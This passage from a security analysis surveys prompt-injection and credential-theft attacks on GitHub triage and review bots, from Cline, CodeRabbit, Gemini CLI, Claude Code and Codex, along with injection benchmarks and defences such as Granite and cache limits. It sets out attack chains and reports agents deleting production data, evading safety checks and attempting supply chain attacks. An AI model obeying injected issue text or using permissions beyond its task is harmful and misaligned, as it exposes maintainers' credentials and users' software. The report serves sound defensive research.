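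A person had started the agent and it was allowed to make changes, so it was not a pipeline bot with a reading task. But as with many pipeline credentials, someone had created this one for a small job and left it where another program could find it, without knowing how much it could do.

### Bots that nobody attacked

These cases show that a minor job can lead to serious harm, but not how often it does. Projects write post-mortems about serious failures, not about a triage bot that has run for a year without trouble or a stranger who tricked a bot into applying the wrong label.

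Calculating a rate would require knowing how many similar bots exist, how long each was exposed and how many were attacked. The closest available count is Wang and colleagues' 496 open routes, but it doesn't show how many lead to a publish credential. The number of bots like Cline's that were never attacked is unknown, as is the number that received a malicious issue and didn't act on it.

Published cases may also leave out successful attacks that nobody detected. The person who released Cline 2.3.0 installed a conspicuous program, and TanStack's maintainers say they were lucky that the malware broke their tests, which made it easier to notice. A thief who copied a token and waited would leave much less evidence. Omitting bots that were never attacked makes the danger look greater than it is, while omitting any undetected thefts makes it look smaller, and the published cases don't show which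 effect is larger.

The table compares what each job was for with what it could reach. Direct permissions are those of the job or tool where the incident began. For Cline, the link is the route that Cline and adnanthekhan describe, but its use in the theft is an inference.

| Case | Stated task | Direct permissions | Authority reached | Link used | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline, 2026 | Triage new issues | Read the code, write to issues | Release the command-line tool and editor extension | Cache shared with the nightly release (inferred) | About 4,000 downloads of a version that installed an unwanted program |
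| Nx, 2025 | Check pull request titles | Read and write the repository | Publish nx packages | Release workflow that could run on any branch with the npm token | Malicious versions available for four hours, with over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens leaked |
| TanStack, 2026 | Measure package size | Read the code | Publish TanStack packages | Cache shared with the release job | 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, and a break-in at Grafana Labs |
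| tj-actions, 2025 | List changed files | Those of each job that used it | Read the secrets in those jobs | Version tags redirected to altered code | Secrets printed in build logs |
| Codecov, 2021 | Upload test coverage | Those of each customer's job | Read credentials in customers' environment variables | Altered upload script | Credentials exposed over two months, including a signing key |
| PocketOS, 2026 | Routine work in staging | Read files and run commands on a developer's machine | Delete production data | Account-wide token in an unrelated file | Three months of records missing for more than a day, later recovered |

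## What researchers reached through vendors' own triage and review bots

Published incidents leave out the bots that nobody attacked, but security researchers have tested some of those. Between January 2025 and November 2026, they reported flaws in bots from CodeRabbit, Google, Anthropic, GitHub and OpenAI. Several of these bots ran in their vendor's own repository. A successful demonstration proves that the tested configuration contained a path from an outsider's text or code to a credential, but not how often attackers would find or use that path.

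### A review bot that could write to its customers' code

CodeRabbit's bot reviews pull requests with a language model and posts its findings as a comment. Customers install it as a GitHub App. In *How We Exploited CodeRabbit*, Amiet (2025) counted more than 80,000 installations and listed the app's permissions, which include write access to code, issues and pull requests. Posting a review requires write access only to pull requests.

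For the test, Amiet opened a pull request in a new private repository. CodeRabbit ran ordinary code-checking tools on the files, and one of those tools ran a program from the pull request on the company's production server. The server held the private key that CodeRabbit uses to identify itself to GitHub as the app. Anyone with that key can request a token for any account that has installed the app. The app couldn't edit workflow files, but its write access to code also covered releases, so someone who stole the key could have replaced the files that users download from a project's release page.

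The language model reviewed Amiet's test pull request and warned of a critical security risk, while the server ran the code anyway. Amiet didn't need to mislead the model, so one that was harder to fool would not have stopped the code from running.

The title of Amiet's article claims write access to a million repositories. That number comes from CodeRabbit's website and, as Amiet acknowledges, probably includes repositories on other services, where a GitHub key wouldn't work. The count of installations is more reliable, though one installation can cover many repositories. Amiet tried the key on a couple of installations and went no further than listing CodeRabbit's own private repositories.

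Amiet reported the flaw on January 24, 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company replaced its credentials within three hours and moved the tool into an isolated environment within twelve. It found no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data. The repairs it lists don't include reducing the app's write access.

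Kudelski Security, Amiet's employer, had earlier found similarly excessive permissions in Qodo Merge, another review bot. A comment on a pull request could expose the bot's token, which by default gave write access to the repository.

### Google's triage bot

Google develops Gemini CLI, a coding agent run from a terminal, in a public repository with more than 100,000 stars, and used the agent there to triage new issues. In December 2025, *PromptPwnd*, by Daelman of the security company Aikido, showed how an issue's text could lead this bot to publish its own credentials.

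The triage job held a key for the Gemini model, an access token for Google Cloud and a workflow token with write access. Because it needed to comment on and edit issues, it could also publish anything it could read. Daelman tested a private copy of the repository with test credentials, and the bot posted the model key and the workflow token in an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report. Aikido says the same pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies. However, it had confirmed working attack paths in only some of the workflows, and some required a collaborator's access.

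Google's repair closed the path that Aikido had found, but the bot's job still had access to valuable credentials. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, 2026) describes how researchers at Pillar Security used a public issue to gain control of the same repository. A flaw in Gemini CLI let the triage agent use tools that Google had not allowed. The agent could then collect secrets from its job, and an attacker could use those to obtain a second token with full write access. With that token, the attacker could have changed the code that Google ships to Gemini CLI's users.

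SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* reports that at least eight other Google repositories used the same workflow template. Google released a fix on April 24, 2026. The GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Lisichkin's *A WIF Of Fresh Access* (August 2026) described a path from a Gemini CLI issue to one of Google's cloud projects. The job could exchange its identity for temporary cloud credentials, and one of these could be used to act as a more privileged account. A review of the repository's token permissions would have missed the flaw because the rights were defined in Google Cloud. Google has fixed this flaw too.

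### One approach, three vendors

In *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft*, Guan (2026) reports similar results from three products. He worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the second and third.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security faults. Text in a pull request's title led the bot to post its Anthropic key and workflow token in its review. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues, posted its Gemini key as a public comment.

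The third, GitHub's Copilot agent, writes code, so it doesn't have a reading task. It also starts only when someone assigns it an issue, though the issue can contain instructions that person won't see. Guan got past three protections GitHub added and reached four credentials, including a personal access token.

All three companies paid Guan, but their responses differed.

- Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, paid $100, blocked one command and revised its documentation. It said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objects that blocking single commands leaves others that can do the same thing.
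- Google accepted the report and paid $1,337.
- GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and paid $500. It called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring further restrictions.

The first path is limited because a stranger's pull request has no access to secrets unless the repository's maintainers have chosen a more privileged trigger.

On June 5, 2026, Microsoft described another flaw in Anthropic's products, in the general Claude Code action. Anthropic had kept the job's secrets away from one of the agent's tools but not from another. Microsoft's researchers obtained the Anthropic key in a lab workflow that people without write access could start. They reported the flaw to Anthropic on April 29, and Anthropic fixed it on May 5. The key alone can't change code, but Microsoft says the flaw might also have exposed other credentials available to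 the job, so the harm would depend on what else a maintainer had put there.

### From Anthropic's triage bot to its GitHub App

RyotaK of GMO Flatt Security found more serious attack paths through the Claude Code action, including one through Anthropic's own repositories. A flaw in the action's check on who could start it let strangers run it. RyotaK's example was the bot that triaged issues for Claude Code. The bot's job could exchange its identity for the Anthropic GitHub App's token, which had write access to code and workflow files.

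A similar bot worked in the repository that holds the Claude Code action. Someone who took over the bot could have altered the action, which thousands of public workflows use. RyotaK says this would have compromised every repository using the action. That is probably too strong, since projects pinned to an exact earlier version would have kept running it, but few projects do this. RyotaK reported the flaw on January 12, 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

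The other path didn't require a flaw in the check, because Anthropic had set the triage bot to accept anyone. It worked in projects that also ran Anthropic's default bot, which answers maintainers who mention it:

```
stranger's issue -> triage bot -> maintainer's issue -> answering bot -> app token
```

The triage bot's token allowed edits to any issue, including one written by a maintainer. The answering bot trusted maintainers' issues, so it would treat the altered text as a request from someone with write access. The answering bot could also obtain the app's token.

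Moazen and colleagues rate write access to issues low, which is reasonable if people read what is posted there. Here a bot read it, and that bot was allowed to obtain write access to the code, so a misleading message could give a stranger control of the repository.

RyotaK reported this configuration on January 17. The repairs took several rounds between February and April because RyotaK kept finding ways around them. The action now ignores issues and comments edited after the workflow starts. Anthropic rated the vulnerabilities 7.8 out of 10 and paid $4,800 in total.

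### From OpenAI's labeller to its npm package

OpenAI's issue labeller for Codex separated the model from the job that attached the labels. Even so, Worty and Madder (2026) of the security company Depi say in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* that they found a path from an issue to control over the official Codex package on npm.

Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, a Russian account whose title says that Codex's sandbox failed to hold the agent, sets out the chain:

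```
issue -> labelling agent -> job's tokens -> cache -> build job -> release workflow -> npm
```

OpenAI had not given the agent the job's tokens, but the researchers escaped the agent's sandbox and obtained them. With those tokens, they could place altered files in a cache for a more privileged build job. From that job, an attacker could create a false release. If a maintainer responded as expected, a workflow that could request an identity token would start, and npm would accept a package from that workflow under trusted publishing. This path contained no stored npm token to steal.

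Depi has good evidence that the early steps of the chain work in its own setup, but nobody has shown that the full chain worked against OpenAI's original setup. Worty and Madder describe their target with the words "Not a demo package. Not a test environment." According to Antipov, however, Depi ran commands and extracted tokens in its own test environment, and didn't show that it could release a malicious version of Codex. Depi tested the escape with a sandbox that allowed writing, while OpenAI's public workflow gave the agent a read-only one. GitHub had also restricted cache writes in June 2026, so the cache step depended on the permissions of the particular workflow.

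By the time the account appeared in November, OpenAI had changed the labeller to call a model that has no tools for running commands. The labeller still works, which suggests that it never needed an agent that could run them. OpenAI initially paid Depi $1,000 and was still considering the final amount.

Another of OpenAI's bots looked for duplicate issues. Its first model run read a stranger's text without a GitHub token, and a second run held the token and applied the label. The two runs shared a working directory, so the first could leave text there that the second would treat as instructions. OpenAI later split them into separate jobs with separate copies of the files. Novee Security found the flaw, and eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* covers its work on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. All three companies released mitigations.

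### Credentials held directly and credentials reached in steps

| Bot and task | Credential reached | How the bot reached it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeRabbit, reviewing pull requests | Key for an app with write access to code | Held on the bot's server | January 2025 |
| Google's bot, triaging Gemini CLI issues | Model key, cloud token, workflow token | Held by the job | Within four days of Aikido's report |
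| The same bot, Pillar's first path | Token with full write access | Through other secrets in the job | April 24, 2026 |
| The same bot, Pillar's second path | Access to a cloud project | Identity exchange | By August 2026 |
| Claude Code Security Review, checking pull requests | Model key, workflow token | Held by the job | One command blocked by April 2026 |
| Gemini CLI Action, handling issues | Model key | Held by the job | No date given |
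| Copilot agent, writing code for assigned issues | Four credentials, including a personal access token | Held by processes beside the agent | Further limits under study in April 2026 |
| Claude Code action, reading issues in Microsoft's lab | Model key | Held by the job | May 5, 2026 |
| Anthropic's bot, triaging Claude Code issues | App token with write access to code | Identity exchange | January 16, 2026 |
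| Triage bot in a project with Anthropic's answering bot | App token with write access to code | Second bot, then identity exchange | February to April 2026 |
| OpenAI's bot, labelling Codex issues | Right to publish on npm (not shown end to end) | Cache, build job, then identity exchange | By November 2026 |

A maintainer could have found most of the directly held credentials by listing what each job could load. CodeRabbit was an exception, because its customers could see the app's permissions but not the key on the company's server.

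That kind of list is less useful when a bot reaches a credential in steps. For example, Anthropic's triage job could request an identity token, whose value depended on what Anthropic's server would give in exchange for it. A reviewer would have had to check what every outside service that recognised the job would give it, and then which other bots read what this one could write.

Most of what the bots held directly was model keys and workflow tokens. Most paths to the code or packages of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI needed at least one more step. Researchers chose these few cases because they looked promising, so the pattern may not hold for other bots. But it suggests that removing surplus secrets from a job, though worth doing, can leave the more serious paths open.

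### Who is responsible for an unsafe setting

Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly claim a safer default, because their actions refuse to start for people without write access unless a maintainer turns that restriction off. Anthropic's documentation labels the setting that does this "RISKY" and reserves it for workflows with very few permissions. Daelman says it is dangerous to open either action to everyone, but adds that Codex becomes vulnerable only if the maintainer also weakens a second protection.

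The researchers point out that the vendors themselves used the setting they warned maintainers about. Anthropic's triage bot for Claude Code and OpenAI's labeller for Codex both accepted input from anyone. It is hard to blame maintainers for ignoring a warning when the company that wrote it made the same choice. A bot also more or less needs this setting to triage strangers' issues.

RyotaK also argues that the use Anthropic recommended was unsafe. The documentation described labelling with only `issues: write` as acceptable, but that permission lets a bot edit other people's issues. The job also needs a model key. At the time, the action posted a public summary of its work by default, and a misled bot could reveal what it had read there. RyotaK advises against using the setting at all, after reporting about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

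I find no comparable reply for maintainers who went beyond the documented limits, as Cline did when it gave its triage bot a shell.

Warnings also have to reach people who installed a bot months earlier. *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and GitHub paid for Guan's findings but didn't publish advisories or assign CVEs, the public identifiers that help users and scanners recognise a known flaw. Maintainers with older versions might never have heard about the problem. Google did publish an advisory for Pillar's finding later that month.

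CodeRabbit's customers could choose which repositories to give the app but not where the company ran its tools, so there was no customer setting to dispute. CodeRabbit called the failure "an oversight on our part" and took full responsibility.

### Tests on copies and attempts in public

Amiet's evidence is unusually direct because the key came from a production server and worked on real installations. Aikido, Guan and Microsoft used copies, test repositories or labs, which avoided harm to the projects. But a copy can have different settings from the original, as the doubts about Depi's sandbox show.

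A demonstration can also make a path look easier to find than it was. Microsoft's researchers first gave an AI model access to the runner and let it search for an hour, but it didn't find the flaw. They found it only after giving the model the action's code and directing its analysis.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders are trying similar attacks. Microsoft began its work after seeing prompt injection attempts in public repositories that used several vendors' products. In a fork of a large documentation project, an issue disguised as a feature request led a bot to open a pull request containing a hidden script. If someone had merged it, the script could have stolen login sessions from visitors to the site. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test which instructions worked.

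RyotaK says attackers had exploited variants of the unsafe Claude Code configuration before June 2026, and gives Cline as an example. Daelman says it is "almost always possible" to leak a privileged token when a stranger can start the Claude Code action, but doesn't say how many attempts this is based on. Neither reports how many attempts failed.

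## How often a bot can be steered in controlled trials

In a controlled trial, researchers run a prepared set of attacks against the same agents and report the share that worked. Published rates range from under 1% to 100%, and a single model's rate can vary several-fold between tests.

### Malicious issues given to coding agents

Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) ran the trial closest to a triage bot's situation, *IssueTrojanBench*. They tested whether instructions planted in a GitHub issue, or in material attached to it, could lead a coding agent to do something unsafe while working on the issue. They started with six legitimate issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, and produced 696 malicious versions by varying the attack, its location and its presentation. They gave every version to six combinations of agent and model, for a total of 4,176 runs. According to Promptfoo's *Malicious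 GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents*, the agent carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 runs, or 66.5%.

Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench* (2026) gives the rates by type of attack:

| What the attack asked the agent to do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Install a disguised malicious package | 96.6% |
| Change its own settings to turn off confirmation prompts | 84.7% |
| Create a hidden script that would run later | 59.8% |
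| Start an excessive number of processes | 24.9% |

The agents complied most often when the request looked like ordinary development work, such as installing a package. *66.5% Bypass Rate* (2026), by Hyrax, a company that sells code review, notes that developers install packages all the time and reports that even the most resistant model complied with this attack in most runs.

Results varied widely by model. GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the unsafe action in 84.8% of its runs, GPT-5.4 in 73.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.1%. The choice of agent apparently made no difference. Singh and colleagues ran all three models in Cursor, the two GPT models also in Codex Desktop, and Sonnet also in Claude Code. The published percentages imply that each model carried out the action the same number of times in both of its agents: 590 of 696 runs for GPT-5.3 Codex, 512 for GPT-5.4 and 286 for Sonnet.

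Such exact agreement is odd, because language models usually vary from run to run. It would be less surprising if many of the 696 versions were so alike that they succeeded or failed together. That would also help explain why five of the six places where the researchers put the instructions had the same success rate, 72.2%, and why translating the text into Mandarin or shrinking it made almost no difference. The trial may therefore provide much less information than 4,176 independent runs would.

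### Who stopped the attacks that failed

The attack failed in 1,400 runs. Daniel Vaughan attributes 1,160 of these failures to the model's explicit refusal and 240 to distrust of the text's source, such as the hidden description attached to an image, so he attributes none to the agent framework, the software that surrounds the model and runs its commands. Hyrax attributes the 240 to the framework but adds that they also depended on the model's judgement. Singh and colleagues say in their abstract that rejection came "almost entirely" from the models.

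The agents ran in autonomous mode, so nobody approved their commands. Approval is one of the main protections that agent frameworks offer, so the result of "none" is less damning for agents whose developer reads each request. The trial is a fair test of pipeline bots, which normally run unsupervised too. It covered OpenAI's Codex Desktop but not the command-line version, whose default sandbox blocks network access.

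*Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), a study of malicious installation instructions, suggests that the framework can affect whether a model catches an attack. According to Daniel Vaughan's summary, the same model caught an attack in one framework and installed the package in another. Bagmar and Saraf also found that coding agents install Python packages without inspecting the contents, and that none ran a security tool first.

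Bots have also been steered outside laboratories. Schneier on Security's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (2026) describes researchers who examined 8,265 files that websites publish for language models to read. Of these, 120 pointed to packages or domain names that nobody had registered. The researchers registered a handful and put harmless packages there that reported back when a machine ran them. A Fortune 500 company's machine reported within an hour, and a few dozen more followed. The reports showed that coding agents, including Claude and Codex, were involved. A package name in a public document was enough to get these agents to install the package, but the experiment gives no rate because nobody knows how many agents read the files and installed nothing.

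### Newer models

The models in IssueTrojanBench were already being replaced when the paper came out on July 22, 2026. Three days later, Daniel Vaughan's *IssueTrojanBench and the Malicious Issue Attack Surface* (2026) noted that the benchmark did not include OpenAI's then-current GPT-5.6 family. OpenAI has since replaced that family with GPT-6, and Anthropic released its latest models in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on any of these newer models.

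Newer models would probably resist injected instructions more often. *CodeIPI*, a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, places such instructions in issues, code comments and README files while an agent fixes a bug. Between two generations, the share of injections that Claude models resisted rose from 68.6% to 88.6%, and the share for OpenAI's models rose from 85.7% to 97.1%. The test used only 140 injected samples across four models, so one sample moves a model's score by almost three percentage points. Models flagged the text as a likely prompt injection in only one of the 140 samples, so a maintainer reading the bot's output would usually have had no sign that anyone had tried to steer it.

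### What the developers report

AI companies publish a system card with each major model, describing the tests they ran before release. Anthropic's cards give the most detailed rates for prompt injection. Digital Applied (2026) reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Opus 4.8. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text after seeing what failed. Anthropic allowed 200 attempts per scenario.

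The 0.41% could be the share of attempts that succeeded, in which case 200 attempts would produce a little less than one success per scenario on average. It could also be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts succeeded, which would mean the model is far safer.

hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness* collects Anthropic's rates for two other settings, in which the model operates a computer or a web browser. The ranges cover runs with and without extended thinking, and safeguards are protections added around the model.

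| Model | Computer use, one attempt | Browser, no safeguards | Browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8–20.0% | 80.41% | 7.43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0–14.4% | 55.41% | 4.05% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.39–0.43% | 0.68% | 0% |

In the browser, the safeguards cut the rate for the two older models by more than nine-tenths. A maintainer who calls a model from a script may not have the same safeguards in place.

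Later system cards report further progress. Anthropic says Sonnet 5 resists prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6, the model in IssueTrojanBench. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark.

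According to OpenAI's October 7 figures, GPT-6 Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 therefore succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous model family, with few failures in chat and more when attacks came through tools or external content.

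A triage bot doesn't fit neatly into either category, so neither percentage necessarily applies to it. The issue comes from an outsider, but many workflows paste it straight into the prompt.

Google has published less that an owner could use. According to VentureBeat, Google's model card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements but no absolute rates, and OpenAI gave no rates for repeated attempts. Outside tests provide some rates. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard from May 2026, shows attacks succeeding 29.6% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.7% against Claude Opus 4.6. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports that it is the only known benchmark to record any successful attacks against the newer Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has a reason to stress this. If the claim is right, a model with a perfect score on every other known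 benchmark could still be steered by different attacks written around long office tasks.

### Surplus permissions when nobody attacks

A bot might also use permissions it doesn't need when no outsider is steering it, as the agent at PocketOS did when it found a token for domain names. To measure this, researchers could give an agent the same task with only the permissions it needs and again with extra ones, and count how often it uses the extras. There is little evidence on this question, and the nearest published results measure something else.

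*When Developer Aid Becomes Security Debt* examined more than 12,000 actions by five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude, on 93 real software setup tasks. The agents took insecure actions in 21% of their runs, with no attacker involved. However, the models are old, setup tasks involve a lot of installing and configuring, and an insecure action doesn't necessarily use permissions beyond what the task needs.

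Anthropic found a much lower rate when it monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks or, very rarely, started other agents with the checks turned off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task. One task can take many completions, so the share of affected tasks could be higher. The larger problem is that an agent with surplus permissions doesn't need a workaround. If a triage bot with write access to the code edited a file, no check would fail and the edit wouldn't be counted.

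Cybersecurity tests have produced much higher rates. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that the rate of going beyond the authorised target was 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. But in independent evaluations, Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks and created fake identities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model tried to insert malicious code into a real GitHub project.

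These tests show that capable models sometimes exceed their instructions, but in situations very different from sorting bug reports. They can't establish how often a labelling bot with an overly broad token would do the same.

### Why the rates differ

The same model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test:

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | IssueTrojanBench | 84.8% |
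| GPT-5.3 Codex | LivePI, all channels | 27.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | LivePI, group chat only | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | IssueTrojanBench | 41.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | CodeIPI | 11.4% |

The group chat row comes from Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*, where each of the five models failed all 15 cases. An attacker needs only one channel that always works, and an average over several channels can hide it.

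Success rates vary partly with the number of attempts, because each try raises the chance of at least one success. When Opus 4.6 used a computer with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded less than a fifth of the time. VentureBeat, citing the model's system card, reports that persistent attackers succeeded more than half the time, though the two figures may not come from the same test.

Adaptive attacks should also succeed more often than fixed ones. IssueTrojanBench used attacks prepared in advance, so its 66.5% could understate what a persistent attacker would achieve against those agents. Yet Fable 5's rate was 0.41% under adaptive attacks. The newer model probably explains some of that difference, and the choice of scenarios may too.

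How well the attack fits the bot's task seems to matter at least as much. *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* tested attacks that led coding agents to write a patch that passes every test but contains a vulnerability. The agent was writing a patch anyway, so its behaviour would not look unusual. A single-query attack on the OpenHands agent running GPT-5 mini succeeded 40.7% of the time for one kind of information leak. The benchmark in *Trojan Horse* (2026) is also designed to be realistic, using complete repositories and tasks based on their actual issues and commits.

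The attack best suited to a triage bot would ask for a particular label or comment, and the bot would probably comply readily. None of these rates accounts for whether another program then acts on the result.

A low rate of successful attacks can also mean that a bot is less useful, since a bot that ignored every issue would resist every attack. *RepoGuardBench* therefore measures both whether an agent still repairs the code and whether it resists the injection, in 2,340 runs on small open-weight models.

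### What an owner can take from a rate

The owner of a public triage bot can use these trials to choose a model, provided the models were compared in the same test. A bot installed a year ago may still call an old model, so the owner may want to check which one the workflow specifies. The gap between Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the browser tests was more than fiftyfold without safeguards.

Most of these trials used agents that could edit files and run commands, so their percentages are a poor guide to bots with less access. A labeller without a shell can't install a package, so the 96.6% doesn't apply to it, though it would have been relevant to Cline's triage bot, which had a shell. The trials also don't measure how often strangers will try to steer a bot.

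Strangers who do try have advantages that a single-attempt test doesn't measure. Opening an issue is free, the workflow file is public, and an attacker can rehearse on a private copy until something works, as adnanthekhan did with Cline's. An owner should therefore give more weight to success rates for repeated, adaptive attacks, and treat even a low rate as a sign that someone will eventually succeed.

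Owners can run their own trial on a copy of the repository, with the bot's real prompt and tools, dummy credentials and a harmless target action. The result would reflect their bot's behavior better than any published benchmark. But they would need many runs to show that the bot is rarely steered. If none of 100 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%.

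## Which limits on authority have been tested, and how they held

A bot that resists 100 test attacks can still fail against another, so its owner has to plan for a successful attack. The harm from such an attack depends on which credentials the job holds, which other programs act on its files and answers, and what the registry will accept. Researchers and platform owners introduced limits on all of these in 2026. Granite, which Moazen and colleagues built to restrict workflow tokens, is one of the few with experimental results. For most of the others, the best evidence is whether they would have blocked a past attack.

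### Narrower tokens and tools

A maintainer can remove a permission by editing one line of a workflow, but knowing whether the job needs it is harder. GitHub sometimes makes the choice easier by adding a narrower scope. In September 2026, it added one that lets a workflow read alerts about vulnerable dependencies and offers no write access.

Removing a tool, such as a shell, can matter more than removing a permission. OpenAI's Codex labeller kept working after it lost the ability to run commands. A bot that investigates bug reports needs more than a labeller does, but it can usually read and search the code without a shell.

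Granite gives each step in a job its own permissions. It runs on a modified version of GitHub's runner software, which a project has to host itself because outsiders can't change GitHub's own machines. Each step receives a substitute token, valid only while that step is running, in place of the real workflow token. A separate controller receives the step's requests to GitHub and determines which permission each one needs. If the maintainer has approved that permission for that step, the controller swaps in the real token and forwards the request.

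To find out what each step needs, the maintainer first runs the workflow in an observation mode that records requests without blocking any, then reviews the record and turns it into a policy. This only works if the actions are trustworthy during observation, because the record will also include any misuse.

Moazen and colleagues tested Granite's enforcement on ten jobs from eight popular repositories. They altered one action in each job to misuse the job's permissions. All ten attacks worked on the ordinary runner and failed under Granite, including those that tried to steal the real token or bypass the controller. Two of the jobs had reading tasks. One reported file sizes for the graphics library three.js, and its altered action approved and merged a pull request. The other checked the links in a study guide, and its altered action posted phishing comments on issues.

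The researchers also measured how much write access Granite would remove from 42 over-privileged jobs. On average, six steps in each job held write access but only one needed it, so Granite removed it from about 83.3% of the steps that held it. The researchers selected only over-privileged jobs for this test, so the reduction across all jobs would be smaller.

Granite's enforcement made steps 7.9% slower on average, which few projects would notice. It is less clear how many jobs would keep working under a policy, because the compatibility test ran in observation mode. In that test, 39 of 48 jobs ran normally and eight failed on the ordinary runner as well. Granite deliberately blocked the remaining job, which needed a kind of access that could have let a step escape its container. In enforcement mode, Granite rejects every request it can't classify, including all those sent through GraphQL,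 one of GitHub's programming interfaces, so a bot that relies on GraphQL could stop working.

Granite controls only the workflow token, so it doesn't protect a job's other credentials or the files that its steps share. It would have done little about Cline's triage bot, because the bot's token already had narrow permissions and the bot could reach the release through the cache.

### Caches and test releases

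The most direct way to protect a release job from a poisoned cache is to stop it from loading any cache. The job then downloads its dependencies again, which makes releases slower but shouldn't break them. GitHub says a job should always be able to download or rebuild cached files, and advises treating any cached files it loads as untrusted input.

Some tools now disable caching for releases by default. Stillhammer (2026), in *Disable automatic caching for sensitive events*, turned off one action's automatic caching for release events and newly pushed version tags, though maintainers can turn it back on. Caching stays on for ordinary pushes to a branch, and some projects publish from those. TanStack's release job started when a maintainer merged a pull request, so a rule like this would probably not have protected it.

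GitHub's change of June 2026 works from the other end, by stopping jobs that outsiders can start from writing to the default branch's cache. GitHub lists several triggers on each side of the rule:

| Trigger | Can its job write to the default branch's cache? |
|---|---|
| A comment on an issue (`issue_comment`) | No |
| `pull_request_target` | No |
| A new issue (`issues`) | No, according to the general rule, though GitHub doesn't name this trigger |
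| A push, a schedule or a manual start | Yes |
| `pull_request` or `release` | No, but it can write to a separate cache area |

The entry for new issues is a fairly safe inference. Anyone can open an issue on most public repositories, and GitHub runs issue workflows from the default branch, so these jobs fit the rule. The rule should therefore have closed the route through Cline's cache. It would also have closed TanStack's, which began with `pull_request_target`.

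The change causes little disruption, because an affected job logs a warning and continues without saving its files to the cache. A separate workflow, such as one triggered by a push, can fill the cache instead.

The rule depends on who can start a job, not on whose text the job reads. A bot that triages issues nightly runs on a schedule, so it can still write to the cache, even though it reads the same strangers' text as a bot triggered by each issue. If the nightly bot has shell access, a misleading issue could still affect a release through the cache.

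A maintainer can close that gap with `cache-mode`, which limits cache access for a workflow or a single job. Gooding (2026), in *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk*, reported its arrival in mid-September. In GitHub's proposal, the setting can be `write`, `read` or `none`, and the cache service enforces it, so no step can get around the limit. A nightly triage bot has no obvious need for a cache and could use `none`.

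The proposal's default was `write`, so the setting doesn't protect maintainers who don't know about it. It also has to be set correctly in more than one file. One commenter pointed out that a nightly build with write access could still poison a release job that loads the same cache.

Projects can also limit the reach of a poisoned test release by using a separate package and publisher for test releases, as adnanthekhan recommended to Cline. Someone who takes over the nightly job can then publish only to people who chose to install the test package. Those testers remain exposed, and they may include the project's own developers, whose machines can hold credentials for the main package. Nobody seems to have tested this limit, so the case for it rests on how registries define which packages a token can publish.

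Two other changes from June 2026 limit how outsiders can reach the pipeline. According to GitHub, version 7 of the standard action for fetching code refuses the most common ways of running a fork's unreviewed code with the main repository's privileges. GitHub also now lets owners restrict who can start workflows and which triggers are allowed. Both changes help with jobs like TanStack's, which built an outsider's code. They help much less with triage, where the dangerous material is issue text that the bot has to accept from strangers.

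### Separating the reader from the writer

A triage bot can't avoid reading strangers' text, but the program that reads it doesn't have to be the one that changes anything. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the product mentioned earlier for its read-only model job, uses this design:

```
issue text -> model with read access -> requested label -> checks -> job with write access -> label
```

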